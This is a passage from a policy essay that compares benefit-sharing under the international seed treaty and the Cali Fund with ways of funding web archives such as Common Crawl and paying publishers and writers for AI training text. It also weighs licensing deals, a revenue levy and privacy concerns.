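If other breeders may use the new variety freely, the contract only encourages a payment, and the company can lawfully pay nothing.

Under the second, the company pays 0.5% of its sales of all its wheat. It makes no difference whether the other varieties contain anything from the pool, or whether the company restricts them. If the new variety is the only wheat it sells, it owes $50,000 a year. If it sells another $20 million of wheat, it owes

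0.5% × $30 million = $150,000 a year

For a company with a patented variety, the second way is cheaper only if its total wheat sales are less than 1.54 times its sales of that variety, which is $15.4 million in this example. An established company with many varieties will usually prefer the first way, under which it owes nothing until it sells a restricted variety bred from the pool.

### What users have paid

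The Benefit-sharing Fund received $36.85 million from its start until 16 May 2025, according to FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025). Users of the pool paid $824,680 of this, or 2.2%. Most of that, $732,301, came from Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company.

Governments gave 90% of the money voluntarily, with Norway and Italy alone giving 59%. Seed industry associations gave another 3.8%, but nothing in the two-year period under way in May 2025.

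Even if users had made every payment at the lower rate of 0.5%, $824,680 would correspond to only $165 million of sales over almost two decades. Seed companies worldwide sell tens of billions of dollars of seed every year.

The main reason is the exemption for varieties that other breeders may use. In Europe, companies mostly protect new crops with plant breeders' rights, which stop competitors from selling a variety but let them breed from it. A company that does this owes nothing under the first way of paying. Breeding also often takes ten years or more, so a seed requested in 2015 may have produced no sales yet. And a company can avoid the contract entirely by using its own collection or seeds it obtained before the contract existed.

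Genebanks have sent out millions of samples under the contract, but most recipients owed nothing because they never met its conditions for payment. A steward that charged AI developers only when a model met some narrow condition, such as reproducing an article word for word, could also expect little income.

### No agreement in Lima

The treaty's governing body, which decides by consensus, began trying in 2013 to raise more money from users. By the time it met in Lima in November 2025, its working group had held 14 meetings, but member countries still disagreed about which crops to include, how users should pay, and whether users should pay for genetic data as well as seeds.

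Developed countries wanted more crops in the pool, arguing that a wider choice would attract more users and therefore more money. Developing countries had shared their seeds for years and received almost no payments from users, so they wanted better payment rules. Most delegations favoured a subscription, under which a company would pay regularly for access to the pool, because the money would arrive sooner and more predictably. Some developed countries wanted to keep a second option for companies that need only occasional access. Regions proposed rates that sometimes differed by a factor of ten.

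On the last evening, the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed adopting a revised contract at once and agreeing on its rates at the next session. The text arrived late, in English only, after days of closed negotiations. Many developing countries refused to adopt it. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, wrote that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. The revised contract did omit compulsory payments for genetic data, one of the developing countries' main demands.

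The governing body noted the proposal in its report and closed the discussion. It also failed to agree on a fundraising target. The rates it set in 2006 therefore still apply. The founders of a text steward should assume that their first fees will be hard to change if every member has a veto, and should let the board revise them by majority vote.

### When a seed becomes a file

The argument over genetic data has lasted so long because people can take the data from the shared pool without taking the seed. "Digital sequence information" has no official definition, according to the *Guide to the Cali Fund* (2026) from the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It usually means the order of the chemical letters in a plant's or animal's DNA, stored as a computer file.

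A company can use genetic information from a genebank's seed without paying under the treaty's contract. For example, a university gets wheat seed from a genebank and signs the contract. It reads the wheat's DNA and puts the sequence in a public database, as scientific journals often require. A company elsewhere downloads the sequence and finds a version of a gene that helps the plant survive drought. It then uses gene editing to create the same version in its own wheat, or uses the sequence to choose which of its own plants to cross. The company owes the fund nothing because it never received the seed or signed the contract.

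The contract even encourages the second step by asking recipients to share their non-confidential research results. Some developed countries argued that sequence data falls outside the treaty and that payment for it should be voluntary. The African and Near Eastern groups wanted recipients to publish sequences only with the explicit consent of the country that provided the seed. That rule would give provider countries more control over the data, but researchers everywhere would lose free access to much of it.

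Web text passes to people outside the contract in the same way. Someone who downloads Google's C4 collection from another website has text from Common Crawl's pages without having accepted Common Crawl's terms of use. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and each further copy makes it less likely that the holder has agreed.

Copyright gives a newspaper some protection that the provider of a seed lacks. A DNA sequence found in nature generally has no copyright, but an article's copyright covers every copy, however many times the file has changed hands, so the newspaper can sue a developer it has never dealt with. If courts decide that training is fair use, however, the newspaper loses this advantage for training and is in much the same position as a country whose wheat sequences are in a database.

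### The Cali Fund

In 2024, the CBD's member countries gave up trying to trace which company had used which sequence. They agreed instead that companies in industries that rely on sequence data should pay according to their size.

The money goes to the Cali Fund, which opened in Rome on 25 February 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* (2025). The databases stay open. Wageningen University & Research's *Cali Fund launched* says that public databases, academics and public research institutions do not have to pay, though they are asked to share other benefits, such as training and research results.

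The suggested rate is 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The two amounts are equal if profit is 10% of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million at the profit rate or $10 million at the revenue rate.

The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three companies, Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000). Two more had promised a total of $3,571. The first payment came nine months after the launch. TierraViva's chief executive called it an "ice-breaker" in Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

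No country has a law that requires companies to pay or rewards them for paying. Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they worry that a country might charge them again for the same genetic resource. The drug industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

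Another possible reason is that a first payment sets a price for later ones. Britain's two largest drug companies could each owe tens of millions of pounds under the guidelines, according to Carbon Brief's *Revealed*, and a researcher involved in the negotiations suggested that industry bodies did not want to set an unhappy precedent. Similarly, a large AI developer might hesitate to pay a text steward because every publisher could then cite the payment.

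When the CBD's members met in Yerevan in October 2026, they were still discussing whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on products that use sequence data. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11* put this question to ministers three days before the meeting closed. The president's draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference. It also proposed annual certificates for companies that pay, and early grants once the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), and will meet again in 2028.

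Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, because governments could still create stronger incentives. But the first twenty months are very discouraging as a test of voluntary payment.

### How far the comparison with web text holds

| Point | Seeds | Web text | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Depositors own what is in the vault; CGIAR centres hold their collections in trust | Millions of people and companies own the copyright; the archive owns almost none of it | For the backup, yes; for the pool, only with owners' consent or a new law |
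| Copying | A genebank has to grow new seed | Anyone with the file can copy it at almost no cost | Only for sequence data |
| Upkeep cost | Freezers, testing and regrowing | Storage, new equipment, security and deletion | Yes |
| Number of contributors | 155 members and a limited number of genebanks | Millions of websites | No |
| Enforceability | Each recipient signs a contract, and FAO can act for the pool if one breaks it | Downloads can be anonymous, and training is hard to detect | Only if the archive registers its users |
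| Harm from release | Mainly lost income for the provider | Lost income, and exposure of private or defamatory material | No |

The seed vault is the easiest part to imitate. An archive could encrypt its WARC files, keep the keys and send the files to an institution in another country. The institution could not read the pages or pass them to an AI company, so publishers would have little reason to object to the extra copy. EU law already lets libraries and archives copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them.

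Deletion would need more thought than it does in Svalbard, because an archive that agrees to destroy every copy of an article also has to deal with the sealed copy. It could encrypt each capture with its own key and destroy the key when it deletes the capture. The November 2026 crawl would need 2.2 billion keys, or about 70 gigabytes. The archive would have to guard them carefully, because losing them would make the backup unreadable.

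An endowment suits web archives too, but it would have to grow with the collection, which gets larger every month. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the November crawl's WARC files costs about $23,000 a year. If an endowment can safely spend 4% of its value each year, keeping that crawl indefinitely would require about $580,000. A year of monthly crawls would require nearly $7 million, more than four times Common Crawl's income in 2024. Falling storage prices would reduce the sum, and one backup copy would roughly double it. A steward with limited money might endow the captures from before 2022 first, since nobody can collect those again.

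Voluntary payment has worked slightly better for text than for seeds. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Common Crawl $1 million in 2023 and 2024, more than all users of the treaty's pool had paid in almost two decades. But neither company has to keep giving, so a steward that needs a reliable income from developers will need a law that requires them to pay.

Such a law could use the Cali Fund's formula, which doesn't require proof of what went into a model. At 0.1% of revenue, a hypothetical AI company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $20 million a year, most of what the Internet Archive spent in 2024. The law should leave out the formula's option of paying a share of profit instead, because a developer that was losing money would owe nothing, however much text it used.

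The treaty's pool is much harder to reproduce. Governments could create it because they already ran many of the genebanks, and they could agree to send the money to a common fund because few providers had a legal claim to a particular share. Governments control very little of the text on the web, and the owners of that text do have such a claim. Newspapers in particular would expect the money to go to them, as it did in Norway, rather than to a general fund.

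Personal information is a further reason for caution. A genebank that sends out the wrong packet of wheat harms hardly anyone, but an archive that releases a teenager's deleted blog may harm its writer for years, and paying into a fund does not undo the harm. The treaty's rule that everyone gets access on the same terms is therefore safe only for the part of a web archive that someone has checked for personal information.

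## Who would gain and who would lose?

Under open download, which is Common Crawl's current practice, anyone can copy every file for free. Under closure, publishers block the archives' crawlers and have their old pages deleted, and developers who want the text buy private licences. Under a steward, everyone could read single pages, researchers could analyse the whole collection on the archive's computers, and developers would pay for bulk copies according to their size.

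| Group | Open download | Closure and private licences | Steward with tiers and fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Free text on top of their own crawls | Lose a free source; keep old copies, crawlers and money for licences | Pay fees, with less legal risk |
| Small and academic developers | The same free text as Google | Keep old datasets; can afford little new text | Low fees, but applications and limits |
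| Publishers | No payment from the archive | Large ones earn licence fees, most others nothing | A modest shared income and more say |
| Individual writers | No payment and little say | Paid only if their publisher shares the fee | Perhaps a small payment; can withdraw |
| Speakers of smaller languages | Some text, thinly collected | Depend on foreign companies or a national project | More text if the steward seeks it out |
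| Historians and other readers | Bulk data and dated copies | Gaps that grow every year | Dated copies, some after a delay |

### Does closure help the largest companies?

Baack reports that Gil Elbaz started Common Crawl because he feared that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". If he was right, closing the archive would restore some of Google's advantage.

The size of that advantage is hard to determine. Palmieri and Hufnagel report in *Google’s AI advantage* that, on Cloudflare's network over two months up to January 2026, Google's crawler reached about 714 times as many different pages as Common Crawl's and 1,802 times as many as the Internet Archive's. It reached less than twice as many as OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers.

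The ratio of 714 probably doesn't hold for the whole web. Common Crawl collects a little over 4 billion pages in two months, and 714 times that is about 3 trillion, more than twice the highest estimate of Google's index. Cloudflare's customers probably block Common Crawl more often than other sites do. Cloudflare also sells blocking tools and wants regulators to make Google split its crawler in two, so it has an interest in the comparison.

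The reason for Google's lead is less doubtful. Few sites block Google's crawler, because a site that does disappears from Google Search. The vendor TechnologyChecker lists Cloudflare's counts of robots.txt rules for 30 September 2026, in which 430 rules refused Common Crawl's CCBot and 165 admitted it, while 322 refused Googlebot and 289 admitted it. Many of the rules refusing Googlebot cover only part of a site, such as its login pages.

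Large companies would still lose something if the archive closed. EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and most of those assessed in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, list Common Crawl. Almost none specify which crawls the developers used. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that the official template also doesn't ask how much text came from each source, so a company that used a few pages gives the same answer as one that used trillions of tokens.

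The summaries are more useful for showing what other data sources each developer has. Maynard found that the makers of Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 report no crawling of their own and no commercial licences. OpenAI and Meta report training on data from users of their own products. If Common Crawl closed, OpenAI would lose one source among several, while the makers of Bielik would lose access to new web text unless they built a crawler or found another supplier.

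Small developers already hold old copies of C4, FineWeb and similar collections, so closing the archives would hurt them mainly by cutting off pages written from now on. The gap would widen each year. Closure would also hurt them more than the opt-out experiments suggest, because it would remove the pages that can replace blocked ones.

Closure would improve the largest companies' position relative to their smaller rivals, and Google's most of all, even though it would raise costs for every company that had to buy licences. It would also hurt people who don't build models. Common Crawl counts more than 12,000 research papers that cite its data, and Baack writes that researchers from various fields were the majority of its users for most of its history. Nobody can count today's users, because downloads are anonymous.

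A steward wouldn't automatically be better for a small developer than the present arrangement, because Common Crawl's files are already free and require no application. The steward would have to offer something that Common Crawl can't, such as permission to use the text, to make up for requiring an application.

### What licences pay, and to whom

Companies rarely publish the terms of their licences, but the press has reported some prices. In the table, the figures for News Corp's deal with OpenAI and The New York Times' deal with Google come from The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Meta's price comes from Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026), Amazon's from Quartz (2026), and Reddit's forecast from The Information.

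| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| The New York Times | Google | $100 million |
| Reddit | Several AI developers | Over $66 million expected in 2024, about 6% of revenue |
| Norwegian newspapers and journalists | The state | About $4.5 million a year |

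These deals differ in scope, and several cover access to current articles as well as training. They aren't all exclusive, since News Corp has sold to two competitors. The barrier for a start-up is the price. If it paid what OpenAI pays News Corp and Amazon pays the Times, it would spend at least $70 million a year on two publishers.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is much larger than any of these, and equals thirty years of News Corp's income from OpenAI. But it settled claims over pirated copies, so it reflects legal risk rather than the price of training text. Anthropic made its first reported payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, only in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

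Rob Kelly, who used to sell magazine archives, keeps the most complete list of AI licensing deals. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from his newsletter Media and the Machine, counts 91 public deals by June, 48 of them with news publishers. OpenAI had signed 24. A former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly there may be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, so the known prices may not be typical.

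Most publishers have no such deal. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that training licences go largely to high-profile news sources or to companies, like Getty Images, that can gather a lot of material. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, Indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English and individual creators as effectively absent from the market. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are among its donors, but the article sharply criticises both.

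Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are squeezed hardest. Large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to find them, but medium-sized ones are in neither position. Some publishers are trying to bargain from common rules. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants shared licensing standards (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

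An individual writer has even less bargaining power. Botero Arcila writes in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that OpenAI answered the Times' lawsuit by saying that no single source contributes meaningfully to its models. If that is true of a newspaper with millions of articles, a freelancer with two hundred has nothing to bargain with. Of the arrangements in the table, only a collective licence such as Norway's is known to set aside half the money for writers.

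### Does free supply undercut journalism?

Publishers reply that they can't build a market while an archive gives their articles away. The News/Media Alliance says in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* that Common Crawl is making it harder for publishers to license their work to developers. Tobitt reports that Digital Content Next's lawyers also say the free datasets help AI companies build products that compete with the publishers' own. The Alliance warns in DW Akademie's *Generative AI is an Existential Threat to Journalism* that the licensing market "would vanish" if courts found unauthorised scraping to be fair use.

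In principle, a free archive makes it harder for publishers to sell licenses, because a developer has little reason to pay for a file it can download. But Kelly's count of public deals rose from zero in 2022 to 91 in mid-2026, even though Common Crawl was free throughout. The growth shows that buyers want something the archive doesn't supply, but it doesn't show what publishers could have charged without a free alternative.

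AI companies probably want these deals partly for protection from lawsuits and partly for recent news. Most of the deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly estimated that training was central to only 40% to 50% of deals, with more of the money going to articles that a chatbot looks up while answering. A web archive is a poor substitute for those articles. Common Crawl published its November crawl on 23 November, four days after the crawler finished, so a chatbot could not use it to answer a question about the previous night's match. The crawl also holds only a sample of each site.

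The publishers' argument is much stronger for old articles, which are mainly useful for training. A regional newspaper with a back catalogue of 100,000 articles could sell access to them, but Common Crawl gives some of them away. At Norway's rate of roughly ten cents per text, the catalogue would earn $10,000 a year, which would help a small paper but wouldn't cover a reporter's salary. Some British sites ask far more. Ponsford reports that their new terms typically charge £500 for each article a company scrapes without permission. That is a penalty the sites hope to collect in court, and no developer has agreed to it as a price.

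In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". He regards News Corp's deal as good business for News Corp but a misleading example for everyone else. According to the Brookings article, publishers with licences used to get more clicks from AI products than those without, but that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025.

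Blocking crawlers would also stop only those that give their real names, including Common Crawl's. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a trade in content, estimated at $1 billion, that crawlers with disguised identities help to supply. Publishers would lose the archive that researchers use, and their articles would still end up in training data through that trade.

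### What a 1% levy would buy

A levy could pay people whom the licensing market ignores. Suppose that governments charged developers 1% of their revenue from AI models, and that this revenue came to $100 billion a year, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl contains pages from 34.2 million registered domains. An equal split would give each of them

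$1 billion ÷ 34.2 million = about $29 a year

The same sum would cover the archives' spending 34 times over, since Common Crawl and the Internet Archive together spend about $29 million a year. Paying them first would reduce each domain's share by only 85 cents. Even a levy of 0.1% would pay for both archives more than three times over, though it would leave less than $3 for each domain.

The $29 would be difficult to pay out. If it cost $10 to check who owns a domain and send the money, administration would take a third of the levy. Registering a new domain costs around $10 a year, so anyone could make a profit by registering thousands of them and filling them with synthetic text. A million junk domains would collect about $28 million that would otherwise go to real sites.

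A domain is a poor stand-in for a writer, too. Reddit would receive $29 for the work of millions of people, and so would a site with one page. Paying by use or quality would change the result completely:

| Rule for sharing $1 billion | Site with 100,000 captured pages | Site with 20 captured pages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each domain | $29 | $29 |
| Equal share for each of the 2.20 billion pages | About $45,000 | $9 |
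| 80% shared by the 10,000 domains judged best, the rest by all others | $80,000 if chosen | $5.85 if not chosen |

Paying owners by the page would reward those who split one article into ten. It would also favour sites that many others link to, because Common Crawl visits those most. Paying for actual use would be fairer, and the collective licence that Yahoo joined in November does this for AI search. Guaglione explains that payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. A search product can log each article it retrieves, but training leaves no record of which articles influenced the model, and most developers won't say which crawl they used.

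Paying for quality requires somebody to define it. Baack describes how the makers of Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, scored pages by how closely they resembled pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. This was a simple way to filter text, but using it to divide $1 billion would let one website's users decide which kinds of writing earn money.

The levy would do more good as a fund for grants than as 34 million small payments. After paying for the two archives, it could fund about 9,700 grants of $100,000 a year, each perhaps enough to employ a local reporter or to digitise text in a small language. Most people whose pages trained the models would get nothing directly and would benefit, if at all, from better local news and an archive that stays open.

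The levy couldn't replace the largest private licences either. News Corp can earn up to $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta, equal to a tenth of what the whole levy would raise. The Brookings article favours a licence set by law that publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. Large publishers would probably opt out, and developers that already pay them would ask for a lower levy. Legislators could refuse, arguing that the levy pays for all the other text those developers use.

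### People who never agreed to be archived

Payment doesn't help someone who wants to be left out of the training data. Suppose the regional newspaper's 2019 article names a man charged with theft, and a court later clears him. The newspaper owns the copyright, so it can license the article, block crawlers or collect a payment. The man can do none of these things, although he has more to lose if a chatbot repeats the charge.

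Web archives hold a lot of material like this. metehanai's *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question* summarises a Washington Post analysis that found personal blogs and voter registration databases in C4. Some of this material was public for a good reason, but people who register to vote don't expect to help train a language model.

European data protection law gives people more control than copyright does. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the person. Botero Arcila describes how Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 because it believed OpenAI had no such basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI claimed a legitimate interest and added a form for objections. Europeans who used the form had to supply prompts that made the model mention them,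 so they could object only after discovering that it did.

The law also lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. That right does not apply when erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest or historical research. This exception protects a national library much better than an AI developer. How well it protects Common Crawl is less clear, because Common Crawl serves both researchers and companies. American law gives most people no comparable right against a nonprofit archive.

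Under any of the three regimes, the man's name would stay in the copies developers already hold unless those developers agreed to remove it. AIAL finds that developers rarely explain how they keep up with people's requests about their data. A steward's removal notices would help the man only if they covered requests from people named in an article as well as from copyright owners.

Finding private material before anyone complains is harder. Suppose 5% of the pages in the November crawl contained sensitive personal details, and software caught 99% of them. It would still miss 1.1 million pages. These rates are invented, and 99% is optimistic, because software would struggle to tell a politician's address from a private person's. With misses like these every month, a steward could not keep a promise to release only safe pages.

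Some communities object as a group. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of its community's speech and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies because it wants Māori to control the tools built from their language. Copyright law protects owners and privacy law protects individuals, but neither gives the speakers of a language a collective right to refuse its use in AI training.

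But other speakers of small languages want more of their text in the archives. Baack found that Common Crawl's coverage leans heavily towards English. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of other languages to send it web addresses to visit. In 2026, it released a test of language-identification software for 109 languages, built from more than 350,000 lines of text that volunteers had labelled. Software that mistakes one language for another can throw away much of the little text a small language has.

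Inviting people to submit web addresses is a better start than crawling without asking, but a person who submits an address may not own the site or speak for others who write there. A steward could let a community's own institution decide whether developers may copy the community's pages in bulk. The steward would first have to choose that institution, and some speakers of the community's language would rather have a working translation tool than a veto over bulk copying.
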